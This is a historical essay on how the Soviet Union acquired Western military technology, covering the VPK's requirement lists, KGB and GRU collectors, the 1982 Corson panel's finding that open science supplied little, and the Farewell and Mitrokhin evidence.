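# How the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, and what the record implies for AI

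## Who collected Western technology for the Soviet Union, and by what routes?

From at least the 1930s the Soviet Union devoted money and people to acquiring technology from the West (which in the American documents includes Japan), above all for its armed forces. In the 1940s it stole nuclear secrets that helped it build an atomic bomb, and its engineers copied an entire American bomber and produced it as the Tu-4. The CIA described this history in a public report of April 1982, which forms the core of the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). By then the Soviet Union had a yearly list of the technology it wanted, and a large budget and several agencies for collecting it. The agencies used every kind of channel (a route by which technology passes from one country to another), including sales, publications, visits and theft. A panel under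 the physicist Dale Corson concluded in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that open scientific communication (unrestricted publication, conferences, visits and conversation among researchers) had supplied very little of what reached the Soviet military. The same question of publication or theft now arises about artificial intelligence, and the Soviet case provides figures against which to test an answer.

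Soviet acquisition of Western technology became a pressing concern in Washington in 1981 and 1982 for several reasons. Détente had multiplied trade and scientific exchange with the Soviet bloc, but then came the invasion of Afghanistan, the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov and martial law in Poland. Officials also believed, as the National Academies panel reported, that the American lead in military technology was shrinking. More of that technology was dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, so ordinary university and company laboratories were increasingly doing work close to weapons research. In the summer of 1981, President Mitterrand told President Reagan that French intelligence had a source inside the KGB, Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell. According to Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, the 4,000 KGB documents Vetrov supplied were the first hard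 evidence of a collection programme that a few American officials had only suspected. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes how the dispute between the government and scientists became public. In January 1982 the deputy director of the CIA, Admiral B. R. Inman, suggested at a meeting of scientists that they voluntarily submit their results for government review before publication. The next month, the National Academy of Sciences decided to set up the Corson panel. As the panel was finishing its work, the Defense Department intervened in an optics symposium in San Diego that Soviet scientists were attending, and speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, many at less than ten days' notice.

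### From request to delivery

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) was at the centre of the Soviet effort and brought together the ministers who ran the arms industries. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes how the system worked and reproduces entries from the VPK's lists.

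Requests began with weapons designers at institutes and design bureaus in twelve industries, from missiles and radar to petrochemicals, who searched the open Western literature and asked for things they lacked. The VPK turned these requests into entries on its lists, called requirements. Each requirement named a document or a piece of hardware and gave its priority, a spending limit in rubles and the agencies assigned to obtain it. In the mid-1970s the radio ministry, which also built large computers, wanted technical documents on the IBM 370. The VPK gave that job to the KGB and named IBM as the place to look. Three ministries jointly requested memory devices for a cruise-missile computer, and their request got the code for "most critical". In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. It wanted both to copy the machine and to buy it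 in volume, so the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB shared the assignment.

In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy Western documents and hardware, a sum the Pentagon equated with $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. It allotted more than 20,000 rubles for a document on a gyroscope, over 50,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system and more than 1.25 million for an MK 46 torpedo. By the early 1980s it was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed collection requirements a year. Each year collectors fully or partly met about a third of its requirements.

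*Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported that the Soviets took whatever they could from open sources, then sought the rest through illegal purchase or espionage. It estimated that perhaps 100,000 people sifted and circulated unclassified material from the West and Japan. The memorandum was written by six members of the Corson panel who held the highest clearances and received fuller intelligence briefings than their colleagues.

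The collectors' material went to the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT), which processed it centrally for the whole programme and tracked how the defence industries used it. The ministries evaluated what they received. Each year the VPK compiled their evaluations into a report that counted documents and samples obtained, requirements satisfied and rubles saved. It sent the report to the Central Committee of the Communist Party and the head of the government, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. The Pentagon's published statistics use the same measures. Its analysts acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but judged the VPK's totals to be somewhat low.

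The VPK mostly wanted single specimens to study and copy. A factory that needed thirty furnaces or a complete production line turned to a separate programme for bulk buying, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade ran with the intelligence services. This programme relied on diversion, which means moving legally made goods to a forbidden buyer or use, often through front companies or third countries. A Soviet buyer could also divert a computer by obtaining it under a licence for civilian work and then putting it to military use. The two programmes sometimes sought the same products and used the same people, but a count of fulfilled VPK requirements leaves out much of the diversion trade.

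### The collectors

A collector here is any body that the VPK assigned to fulfil requirements. There were at least seven, counting the East European intelligence services as one.

The KGB gave the work to Directorate T, the scientific and technical department of its foreign intelligence arm. Weiss dates the directorate to 1970. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that it had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them served abroad, in units called Line X, and most had scientific training. They worked under cover as embassy science attachés, trade officials or exchange visitors. Some were "acceptance engineers", inspectors whom a Soviet customer stationed at a Western factory, usually for a year or more, to check the goods it had ordered.

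Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had no dedicated scientific corps and instead expected all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect technology. It placed many of them in the offices of the state airline and the merchant fleet, and used academic cover less than the KGB did.

Both services passed some requirements to their East European counterparts, and Moscow gave weapons and economic concessions in return. Poles and Hungarians aroused less suspicion than Russians and could travel more freely in the United States and elsewhere. The CIA's public report describes the case of William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence firm. His recruiter was a Polish intelligence officer who worked as vice president of a Polish-owned machinery importer incorporated in Illinois. They first knew each other as neighbours who shared an interest in sport. Bell, who was short of money, took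 $110,000 over three years for more than twenty classified reports.

The remaining collectors were nominally civilian bodies. The GKNT negotiated scientific agreements with Western governments and allocated scarce hard currency for legal purchases. If it could not get an item legally, it asked the intelligence services to obtain it covertly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a secret forerunner of the April report. The Academy of Sciences sent its researchers to foreign conferences and laboratories, and had exchanged visitors with its American counterpart since 1959. Another exchange, for graduate students and young faculty, brought up to fifty Soviet visitors a year to the United States. According to the National Academies panel, 90 percent of the Soviet participants worked in science or engineering, while most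 of the Americans who went to the Soviet Union studied the humanities or social sciences. The State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations (GKES) also collected openly.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade is the hardest collector to classify because it combined open trade with intelligence work. It operated hundreds of trading organisations and firms around the world, specialised in equipment for making microelectronics, and pursued most of its VPK assignments openly. It also gave cover to hundreds of KGB and GRU officers. One of its departments, the Main Engineering and Technical Administration, appears to have managed the illegal trade. This department formally belonged to the ministry, but intelligence officers largely staffed and ran it, in separate KGB and GRU groups.

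### Channels and controls

The Corson panel listed seventeen channels through which American technology might leave the country, eleven overt and six covert.

| Overt | Covert |
|---|---|
| Equipment bought legally from the United States | Equipment bought illegally from the United States |
| Equipment bought legally through a third country | Illegal diversion through a third country |
| Equipment captured in war | Bribes to Western nationals |
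| Licences and patents | Visitors to the United States from third countries |
| Turn-key plants (factories sold ready to run) | Industrial espionage |
| Joint ventures | Foreign agents |
| Know-how passed on directly in business | |
| Trade shows, exhibits and conferences | |
| Academic exchanges | |
| Open literature, including government publications | |
| Deliberate leaks by the US government | |

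Perhaps three of these rows cover open scientific communication, and one of those also covers trade shows. The rows aren't weighted, so the eleven-to-six split doesn't measure how much technology moved by each route. The routes also convey different kinds of knowledge. Journals and conference talks convey theory and news of who is working on what. Know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing or by working beside others and seldom write down, passes mainly through long stays in a laboratory or factory. The transfer of know-how was what worried American intelligence most about scientific exchanges.

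The government's main tools for obstructing these routes were classification and export control, which the National Academies panel described. It could also write restrictions into research contracts, ask scientists for voluntary restraint or limit visas. Classification limits who may see information, whatever their nationality, at one of three levels: confidential, secret or top secret. Apart from special categories such as nuclear weapons data, officials could classify only what the government owned, produced or controlled, and they could not classify basic research with no clear bearing on national security.

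Export controls govern what goes to foreigners, including much that is not secret. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods and the State Department licensed arms. Both departments' rules also covered unclassified technical data, so explaining a controlled process to a foreign visitor in the United States could legally count as exporting it. Both sets of rules exempted data already in print. Even so, Wallerstein records that in April 1982 customs officers confiscated a computer tape of the Science Citation Index, a guide to published articles, on its way to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The publisher learned that it could get a licence for Hungary but not for Poland or the Soviet Union. The reason given for the difference was the technology of the tape, not the information recorded on it.

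Export controls by one country achieve little if its allies sell the same machine, so Western governments coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, set up in 1949. Its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland, and it kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods. CoCom was based on an informal agreement. Every member had a veto, nobody could penalise a government that ignored a decision, and important sources of technology such as Sweden and Switzerland did not belong.

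### Four ways to sort the same item

Any acquisition can therefore be sorted by who collected it, by method, by the item's status and by its origin. The method may be open, purchased or covert. The status may be public, proprietary (a company's own secret), export-controlled or classified, and sometimes more than one of these. The origin may be a university, a contractor or a government agency. Knowing one of these facts about an item does not tell you the others.

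If a Line X officer accredited as a science attaché goes to a public optics conference and takes home a university physicist's paper that anyone there could have had, the paper counts as a KGB acquisition in a table of collectors. Readers who see it under "intelligence services" will probably imagine a stolen document. In a table of methods or of status, it counts as open source. Both tables are correct, but the "intelligence" total from one shouldn't be compared with the "open" total from the other, because the paper is in both.

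This was not a rare case. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recorded material from a Conference on Integrated Optics as a KGB acquisition that helped Soviet work on fibre-optic communications. Its table of selected Soviet acquisitions lists International Radar Conference documents, collected by the GRU, alongside documents on the American Phoenix missile. Classifying acquisitions by collector can also lead to the opposite mistake. If a genuine trade official buys an embargoed chip-making furnace through a dummy firm, a table of collectors puts the deal outside the intelligence column even though it is covert and illegal.

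Officials switched between these systems without saying so. In its secret paper of February 1982, the CIA wrote that the overwhelming share of militarily significant technology came through clandestine acquisition and illegal trade. In the public version two months later, as the Congressional Research Service reprinted it, the overwhelming majority came from Soviet and East European intelligence services. The first claim is about how the technology was acquired, and the second is about who acquired it. If the services did much of their collecting in the open, the second could be true and the first false.

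In May 1982, Admiral B.R. Inman told a Senate subcommittee that the intelligence services had made about 70 percent of the militarily useful acquisitions, "using clandestine, technical, and overt collection operations" (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982). Most of the rest, he said, came through legal purchases and open publications or from other Soviet organisations. The 70 percent is defined by who did the collecting, while the rest is defined partly by method, so a journal article could be counted in either group depending on who obtained it.

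US estimators noted that Moscow treated all collection for the VPK as intelligence work, whoever did it. It designated the GKNT, the Academy, the GKES and the trade ministry as intelligence collectors alongside the KGB and the GRU, so the label is less informative about a collector than it looks. By that definition, an Academy chemist who photocopied a journal article to meet a VPK requirement had carried out an intelligence assignment.

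## What did the Corson panel find, and how strong was its evidence?

The National Academies' Corson panel published its report at the end of September 1982. The panel agreed with the government that a substantial amount of American technology, much of it directly relevant to military systems, had reached the Soviet Union by many routes. But it wrote that universities and open scientific communication had been "the source of very little of this technology transfer problem".

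The finding is narrower than it first looks. "Very little" means little compared with purchases, diversion and espionage, and the panel had no doubt that openly published basic research had added to the Soviet Union's scientific knowledge. The finding concerned past transfers, and the panel's statement about danger covered only near-term military effects. The study also left out whatever Soviet scientists learned in West European or Japanese laboratories because, as Corson explained in *What price security?* (1983), limited time and resources had confined it to transfer from the United States to the Soviet Union.

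### Where the evidence came from

Six of the panel's nineteen members were current or former university presidents, who had a stake in the answer. But the panel also included a former director of the National Security Agency, four executives of high-technology companies, and William Perry, who had run research and engineering at the Pentagon. The Defense Department was one of the panel's sponsors. Corson reported that the panel was unanimous.

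Every member of the National Academies panel held or received a secret clearance. According to the panel's preface, officials from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer gave the whole panel three secret briefings. The six members with the highest clearance, including Deutch, also met intelligence officials on 5 May and 21 June 1982, with an agenda of their own. They reported back to the others at the secret level, left a secret memorandum at the Academy and published an unclassified version. The panel said its public report completely reflected the main thrust of its findings.

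Science News' *Hearing considers impact of secrecy proposals on science* (1982) described the original plan as an interim report in September and a final one the following March. The panel finished in September, six months early. Its ambitious charge was to examine how far Soviet military programmes had used American research in two or three fields, such as cryptology, very fast integrated circuits and artificial intelligence, and to compare that contribution with what the Soviets gained by other means. The panel commissioned papers, received an analysis from the Rand Corporation and looked at a few fields in some detail, but for the comparison it depended on the intelligence agencies' files.

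### Inman's 70 percent

The panel's closest thing to a measurement was Admiral Inman's estimate that the Soviet-bloc intelligence services had made about 70 percent of the militarily useful acquisitions. He said that only "a small percentage" came from "the direct technical exchanges conducted by scientists and students".

He probably meant a small percentage of the 20 to 30 percent that the intelligence services had not obtained. Hilts understood him that way in *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology* (1982), a Washington Post report on an earlier hearing. In that case, if "small" meant a tenth, scientists and students would account for 2 or 3 percent of the total. Deutch and colleagues took him to mean a very small percentage of all the militarily useful technology, which would be a similarly small share.

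A bigger difficulty is that direct exchanges are only one part of open scientific communication. A Soviet institute that subscribed to an American journal wasn't taking part in an exchange. Publications are in both parts of Inman's estimate, because the intelligence services collected openly as well as secretly. When the National Academies panel repeated his estimate, it changed "direct technical exchanges" to "communications involving scientists and students", which seems to cover papers too. Inman's figures support a low share for visits and meetings, but they don't show the share for publications.

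Inman told two House subcommittees on 29 March 1982 that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem", Hilts reported. He gave no figure, but his remark is more credible because he was pressing scientists to submit sensitive papers for government review, and a larger estimate would have helped his case.

The remark also came five weeks before the subpanel first met with intelligence officials. Deutch and colleagues later wrote that they agreed with his observation about scientists and students. The panel's finding is therefore best read as an endorsement of the agencies' view by people who had the clearance to question it, rather than as an independent estimate.

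*Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the published hearings of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes Inman's account of how the study behind his testimony began. He said technology transfer "had not been a priority topic", and that during the cutbacks of the previous decade the intelligence agencies had given up any coordinated collection or reporting on Soviet acquisition of technology inside the United States. In March 1981 they were asked to pull together everything they knew, which took six months, and the results startled them. But much of the information dated from years when nobody had been gathering it systematically inside the United States.

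His prepared statement gives no method for the 70 percent, so it's unclear whether analysts counted a torpedo and a manual as one acquisition each or weighted items by value. Vetrov's documents may have informed the estimate, but the statement doesn't mention them. The panel wrote that the agencies had so far mostly collected incidents, and had not organised them in a way that would show the relative contributions of American scientific sources or of most other channels. It still quoted the 70 percent in the same chapter. The number is best treated as an informed judgement by officials who had seen the incident reports.

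### The CIA's public report

Inman gave the senators the CIA's public report of April 1982 as the unclassified version of the same study. The report's ranking of channels fits the panel's finding. The CIA judged that intelligence collection and illegal trade had affected Soviet weapons most directly, while legal purchases worked more slowly, through the country's industrial base.

The CIA considered openness a more serious problem than the panel did. In the text that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, it argued that unclassified documents become significant when the Soviets collect them on a massive scale, process them centrally and pass them to weapons designers. Some of these documents had been secret until the United States automatically declassified them after a fixed period. The CIA also listed the fields that Soviet-bloc visitors came to study, from pattern recognition to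 nuclear fusion. It reported that in each of the previous two years, more than a third of the 50 proposals under the exchange for graduate students and young faculty had been completely unacceptable because the United States might lose technology. This is good evidence of what the Soviets wanted to learn, but much weaker evidence of what they did learn.

The CIA also acknowledged that people outside the intelligence services acquired a large volume of technology. Its claim that the services acquired the "overwhelming majority" applied only to technology that the United States considered militarily significant. The result therefore depends partly on who judged significance and how, and a journal article is less likely to be judged significant than a missile component.

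### Four steps from request to weapon

The National Academies panel divided technology transfer into four steps: an adversary tries to obtain information, the information reaches the adversary's country, engineers there absorb it into their own technology, and the country's armed forces become stronger as a result. To establish how much any one channel mattered, analysts would have to trace items from their American origins to specific military applications, and trace enough of them to generalise. The panel observed that this would be hard even for transfers within the United States, where analysts could interview everyone involved.

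| Step | Evidence for all channels | Evidence for the American research community |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Fairly extensive | Intelligence tasks for some exchange visitors; only a small fraction of the total effort aimed at universities |
| Transfer | Isolated but fairly well-documented significant losses | No documented significant loss; a general flow of basic science |
| Absorption | Fragmentary and conflicting | No meaningful intelligence data, according to the subpanel |
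| Military gain | Largely fragmentary | No benefit to any identifiable Soviet weapon system |

The panel regretted that the evidence was best on the least important question, what Soviet agencies wanted. Evidence that an agency wanted an item doesn't show that the agency got it, let alone that the item ended up in a weapon.

The panel more readily accepted the government's claims about the other channels. It considered the evidence of military significance fragmentary, but saw no reason to doubt the government's assertions that Western technology had improved Soviet weapons, saved the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars in research and modernised critical parts of its arms industry.

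This difference in treatment is partly fair, because copied hardware leaves traces. In the report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the CIA pointed to the striking similarities between the silos of the American Minuteman missile and the Soviet SS-13, and to the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers, whose designs followed IBM's. A published measurement could save a Soviet institute a year of work without leaving any comparable trace. Anyone who looks for traced losses will therefore find copied equipment more easily than borrowed ideas, whichever was more common.

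### Theory, recipes and long visits

The panel also made an argument that didn't depend on intelligence files. It distinguished four types of information foreign governments might want from researchers: scientific theory, knowledge of activities and progress in particular fields, information embodied in equipment, and experimental or procedural know-how, which visitors picked up through what the panel called an "apprenticing" experience.

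The National Academies panel argued that theory was unlikely to help the Soviet military much in the near term, because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and slow to adopt new science from any source. Researchers were best able to understand foreign results, but secrecy and compartmentalisation made it hard for them to pass those results on to the designers. If this was right, even a large flow of papers would have produced few new weapons within a few years. But because the argument is about speed, it gives less reassurance about gains over ten or twenty years.

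The panel found that open scientific communication as a whole had caused very little of the trouble, but its main worry, the transfer of know-how, fell within that category. Where research includes developing a manufacturing process, its most valuable product may be a "recipe", the series of practical steps that turns a scientific principle into something a factory can make to specification. The panel thought the underlying concepts had little practical use without the recipe. Universities were doing more work of this kind, especially in microelectronics. The equipment for making a device was often only an extension of the equipment for studying it, and universities had been seeking more support from industry. Corson saw the danger in "the immersion of a suspect visitor in a research program over an extended period", and was much less worried about casual observation.

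The known incidents were mostly minor. Almost all the specific evidence of Soviet collection from American academics involved visitors who abused their status as guests. Deutch and colleagues listed these abuses in order of severity:

- studying subjects outside the agreed field
- failing to account for time, or spending too much of it in the library on unrelated material
- evading the limits on an itinerary
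- breaking the law, for instance by making intelligence "drops" or trying to examine secure containers

The panel knew of one or two incidents of the last kind. The subpanel also noted that some intelligence officials treated heavy library use as suspicious, and remarked that most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses by such criteria.

### "No documented loss" and "no loss"

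The panel examined cases in which the United States had lost critical technology, and officials showed it no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The panel wrote that this negative finding was open to varying interpretations because the evidence was incomplete and anecdotal. The absence of cases is stronger evidence if someone had looked hard for them and if a loss would have been visible.

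The government had checked visitors from communist countries fairly carefully. Since the mid-1950s an interagency committee called COMEX had examined proposed exchanges and advised the State Department and other agencies. According to Deutch and colleagues, it formally reviewed about 7 percent of the programmes it screened and judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of all programmes screened, posed significant problems. If exchange visitors had regularly carried off important military technology, some cases would probably have surfaced in more than 25 years of screening.

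But the government's screening refused some programmes and altered many more to keep visitors away from sensitive work. The low losses therefore don't show that unscreened exchanges would have been equally harmless. The screening was also incomplete, because privately sponsored exchanges were growing and the government had little leverage over them.

For publications and conferences, the absence of cases means much less. The subpanel acknowledged that intelligence agencies had "not specifically focused" on open communication, because they gave priority to finding the larger leaks. Every militarily important loss that anyone had traced occurred outside universities and free communication, so the subpanel called the search for academic losses a "needle in the haystack" problem. A loss through print also wouldn't look like a loss, because reading a journal breaks no rules.

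The panel also wrote that the Soviets collected most of their scientific and technological information by overt means. This is compatible with "very little" if most of the material had slight military value, or if it came mainly from places other than research laboratories. Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had suggested the second possibility in January 1982. *Curbs Being Urged on Data to Soviet* (Boffey, 1982) reported him as saying that the "big leakage" was in trade journals and the open literature, and that it came with having a free society.

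Deutch and colleagues doubted that the huge Soviet staff sifting open literature was an effective way to speed up technology transfer. But this was an educated guess, because they had seen no meaningful data on how well the Soviets moved collected material into military use. Inman told the Senate that the Soviets also combed public sources for anything that would help them aim their espionage better. If a conference paper led a KGB officer to the right laboratory, the result would be recorded as a theft, and the paper's role would go unrecorded.

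The panel's ranking of the channels is more reliable than any estimate of their size. The panel was confident that normal scientific communication had caused fewer significant losses than legal equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. The known losses by those other routes were very large, including hundreds of pieces of chip-making equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and William Bell's reports on future American weapons. To exceed them, open science would have had to cause a great many undetected losses. But the evidence from 1982 can't show whether print supplied 2 percent or 15 percent of what the Soviet military gained.

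### The officials who disagreed

Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, made the opposing case in a January 1982 letter to the journal *Science*, preserved in the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982). He argued that the Soviets were exploiting one-sided exchanges as part of a centrally directed effort to gather military technology. He wrote that 11 of the 25 topics Soviet scientists had proposed under the academies' exchange in 1980 carried a significant risk of losing critical technology. In another case, he said, an American official stopped an exchange on two militarily sensitive topics in metallurgy, but the Soviets then obtained the same information under the heading of corrosion.

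Carlucci's most striking example was S. A. Gubin, who studied fuel-air explosives at a leading American university in 1976–77 under a professor who advised the US Navy on such weapons. While there, Gubin ordered numerous documents on the subject from the government office that sold technical reports to the public. Carlucci wrote that Gubin then returned to his work developing fuel-air explosive weapons. The CIA, apparently describing the same man in its public report, wrote only that he had "almost certainly" gone home to work on related weapons. In another case, a Hungarian physicist passed on what he had learned about magnetic bubble memory, a type of computer storage, on frequent visits to American laboratories. After that case came to light, the US government kept Soviet-bloc scientists out of a 1980 conference on the subject.

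These cases are more troubling than extra hours in a library. Gubin had a long stay with an expert in an applied field, the kind of situation in which the panel feared that know-how would pass. Of the panel's four steps, the attempt is clear and some transfer is very likely. But Carlucci offered no evidence that the visit had improved a Soviet weapon, and because Gubin seems to have worked on such weapons already, it is hard to know what he gained. Carlucci and the panel also disagreed less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Carlucci supported the free exchange of ideas in basic science, and the panel accepted that a few areas of applied research might need limits.

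Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, used more dramatic language in a March speech that the National Academies panel quoted. He compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said the West's "soft underbelly" included the open press and academia's wish to preserve its prerogatives. But the prosecution that Hilts described from Brady's remarks that day was about trade. A California company had sent mirrors for high-power lasers to the Soviet Union through an intermediary in West Germany.

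Officials had a stronger argument about the future. Science News reported that Inman expected universities to become a greater target if the government succeeded in cutting off Soviet espionage. The intelligence agencies told the panel that a shift towards universities had already begun. They expected it to continue because the Soviets had spent a decade increasing their emphasis on emerging technologies, American universities were moving further into those fields, particularly process technology, and tighter controls elsewhere would push collectors towards research institutions.

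The National Academies panel declined to make a forecast. It argued that even if the Soviets did concentrate on basic science, the military benefits would come only in the long run, and the Soviets could get the same science from other countries. The argument from tighter controls also assumed that the government could close the other channels, but in 1982 they were still wide open. CoCom had gaps, and the enforcement agencies were short of resources.

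The panel therefore recommended leaving university research, whether basic or applied, unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing rapidly, with a short time from science to application. It had to have identifiable direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Acquiring it had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. And the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls. Research that met all four conditions might warrant classification. If it did not, the panel would go no further than written agreements that barred nationals of designated countries from working directly on a government-funded project, or gave the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper. The university would keep the right to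 publish. In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which kept the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the means of control where national security required it.

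## What did the Farewell documents show about Line X?

In 1982 the Corson panel complained that the intelligence agencies had not worked out how much each channel contributed. By then, a few officials in Washington already had Soviet documents that recorded thousands of acquisitions. Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's Directorate T, had photographed them for French intelligence. The documents are the best inside view of the Soviet collection programme, but they cover only what the programme ordered and took credit for.

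### How Vetrov's papers reached Washington

According to Peter Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024), the KGB sent Vetrov to Paris in 1965 to buy or steal technology with military uses. In 1970 he crashed his car while drunk. Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of a French electronics firm who also worked with the DST, France's counterespionage service, helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Vetrov went home at the end of that year to a desk job in Directorate T, where he evaluated what Line X officers sent from around the world.

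In 1980 Vetrov got back in touch with Prévost and offered to spy. He preferred the DST to the French foreign intelligence service, which he thought the KGB had penetrated. He began supplying documents in the spring of 1981. His first contact was a French businessman in Moscow. Later he swapped shopping baskets in a market with the wife of a French military attaché. The DST was poorly equipped to work in Moscow, and Oleson reports that the CIA helped by providing a pen that Vetrov could use to photograph documents.

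Accounts of Vetrov's motives differ. Weiss thought they were ideological, while Oleson suggests frustration with the Soviet system and perhaps a personal grudge. The publisher's description of Kostin and Raynaud's biography on LoveReading emphasises drink, a troubled marriage and a failing career. According to Oleson, Vetrov never asked for money, so he had no obvious reason to pad the files.

Mitterrand privately told Reagan about Vetrov at the Ottawa summit in July 1981. The material went through Vice President Bush to the CIA, and Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, read it that October and November. Vetrov's espionage seems to have ended early in 1982. In a Moscow park he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death and wounded a woman, and the investigation uncovered his spying.

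Weiss wrote that the Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983. The French national library's *Vladimir Ippolitovitch Vetrov (1932-1985)* gives his date of death as 23 January 1985. Its date of birth would make him 48 when Mitterrand spoke to Reagan, while Weiss gives his age as 53. Weiss read the documents, and he is more reliable about them than about Vetrov's life.

The size of the dossier is uncertain. Weiss counted 4,000 documents, while Oleson counted about 4,000 pages, which would be far less material because a single annual report could fill dozens of pages. Most public information about the papers is second-hand, though *Farewell* (Ferrant 2015), a volume that grew out of a Paris colloquium, includes a selection of French and American documents in an appendix.

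The accounts agree more closely on what the papers contained. Weiss described a list of the Soviet organisations that collected technology, together with Directorate T's summary reports on its goals, achievements and the items it still lacked. The papers also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West (Oleson says 250) and gave more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Weiss listed losses in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

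The names had the quickest effect. The CIA's deputy director toured Europe to warn NATO governments, and in April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Weiss credited the whole campaign with the expulsion or compromise of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. This number is hard to check because it includes people whom no government expelled. The US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987) also notes that governments often kept expulsions quiet. Weiss acknowledged that some GRU officers escaped, which makes sense because the leak came from inside the KGB.

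He also wrote that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover", which is probably too strong. In 1987 a second expert panel reviewed the intelligence for the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* and still described the Soviet effort as massive, well financed and frequently effective. Line X may have collapsed in Europe, as Weiss said, while other collectors and the diversion trade continued.

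### The figures that reached print

In 1983, a senior French counterintelligence official published an outline of the Soviet system under the name Henri Regnard. The Pentagon then released many of the numbers in a 1985 white paper. The 1987 panel used the same material and warned that its Soviet authors might have inflated their successes to impress their superiors.

Several of the published figures are easy to mistake for one another, particularly those close to 70 percent.

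| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to three-quarters | Line X's own requirements that it fulfilled; no period given | Weiss |
| 50 percent (more than 3,500) | All collectors' requirements that the VPK counted as fully satisfied in 1976–80 | National Academies |
| 60 to 70 percent | Share of those satisfied requirements that Soviet and East European intelligence services fulfilled | National Academies |
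| About 70 percent | Share of acquired items that were under Western export controls, by Soviet estimate | National Academies |
| About 70 percent | Share of the technology "most vital" to Soviet weapons that the intelligence services procured, late 1970s | CIA |

The first two rows and the Pentagon's statement that collectors fully or partly met about a third of their requirements each year can all be true, although they seem to conflict. A collector that failed to get an item one year could try again the next, so success over five years should be higher than success in a single year. The totals support this explanation. If 3,500 was half, the VPK had about 7,000 requirements over the whole five-year plan. By the early 1980s it was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 entries a year, so many of those must have been old requests renewed or amended. Weiss's higher figure also describes only the KGB's scientific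 officers, who may have done better than the trade ministry or the academies.

The other rows measure different things. The 60 to 70 percent figure describes who collected the material. The Soviet estimate about export controls describes the legal status of the goods, and a controlled item could be an unclassified computer that any Western firm was free to buy. By that estimate, about 30 percent of what the Soviets counted was not under export control. None of these figures measures the share of acquisitions that was secret or the share that was stolen.

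The 1987 panel wrote that the export-controlled share was apparently much the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years. Vetrov's spying ended early in the later period, so the figure for those years must either be a projection or come from another source.

According to a declassified CIA text, the Soviets obtained about 30,000 samples of equipment and components and more than 400,000 technical documents, some of them classified, in the late 1970s. Most of this was American in origin, but an increasing share of the American technology was arriving through Western Europe and Japan. A table of where Soviet officers acquired technology would therefore show a smaller American share than a table of where it was developed. The table of acquisitions would also be a poor guide to which country had leaked the most, because an American computer bought in Vienna would be listed under Austria.

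The British economist Philip Hanson also used Soviet files in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*. He was given access to the contents of some of them in the mid-1980s. The date and the subject, military-industrial espionage, suggest but do not prove that these were the Farewell papers. Hanson distinguishes "negotiable" channels, such as buying a machine or a licence, which need a willing seller, from "non-negotiable" ones, such as copying a machine or spying, which do not.

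His distinction helps to explain why so many people in Soviet industry wanted what spies could obtain. Factory managers liked Western equipment because it was better than what Soviet suppliers delivered, and often came sooner. The plan funded any item it included, but planners rationed foreign currency, and CoCom blocked much of what the arms industries wanted most. Weiss saw the same pressure in the United States' 1974 decision to stop exporting its most powerful computers to communist countries. This left Soviet engineers to design their own, aided by whatever Line X could steal.

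### Evidence from the KGB's own archive

Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, provided a second set of evidence from inside the service. In 1972 his superiors put him in charge of moving the foreign intelligence archive, some 300,000 files, to a new headquarters outside Moscow, according to a CIA (2025) review of *The Spy in the Archive*. He copied material from the files, took his notes to Britain in 1992, and worked with the historian Christopher Andrew to publish them. Mitrokhin and Vetrov worked separately and from different papers, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two American reports. But both men were copying the KGB's own assessments of its work.

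The most striking claim in the notes, as Military Wiki summarises them, is that more than half of Soviet weapons were based on American designs. "Based on" could mean anything from copying a missile to borrowing a general layout that Soviet designers had seen in a photograph. The claim is best read as the KGB's opinion of its own importance, since an intelligence service had every reason to believe and report it.

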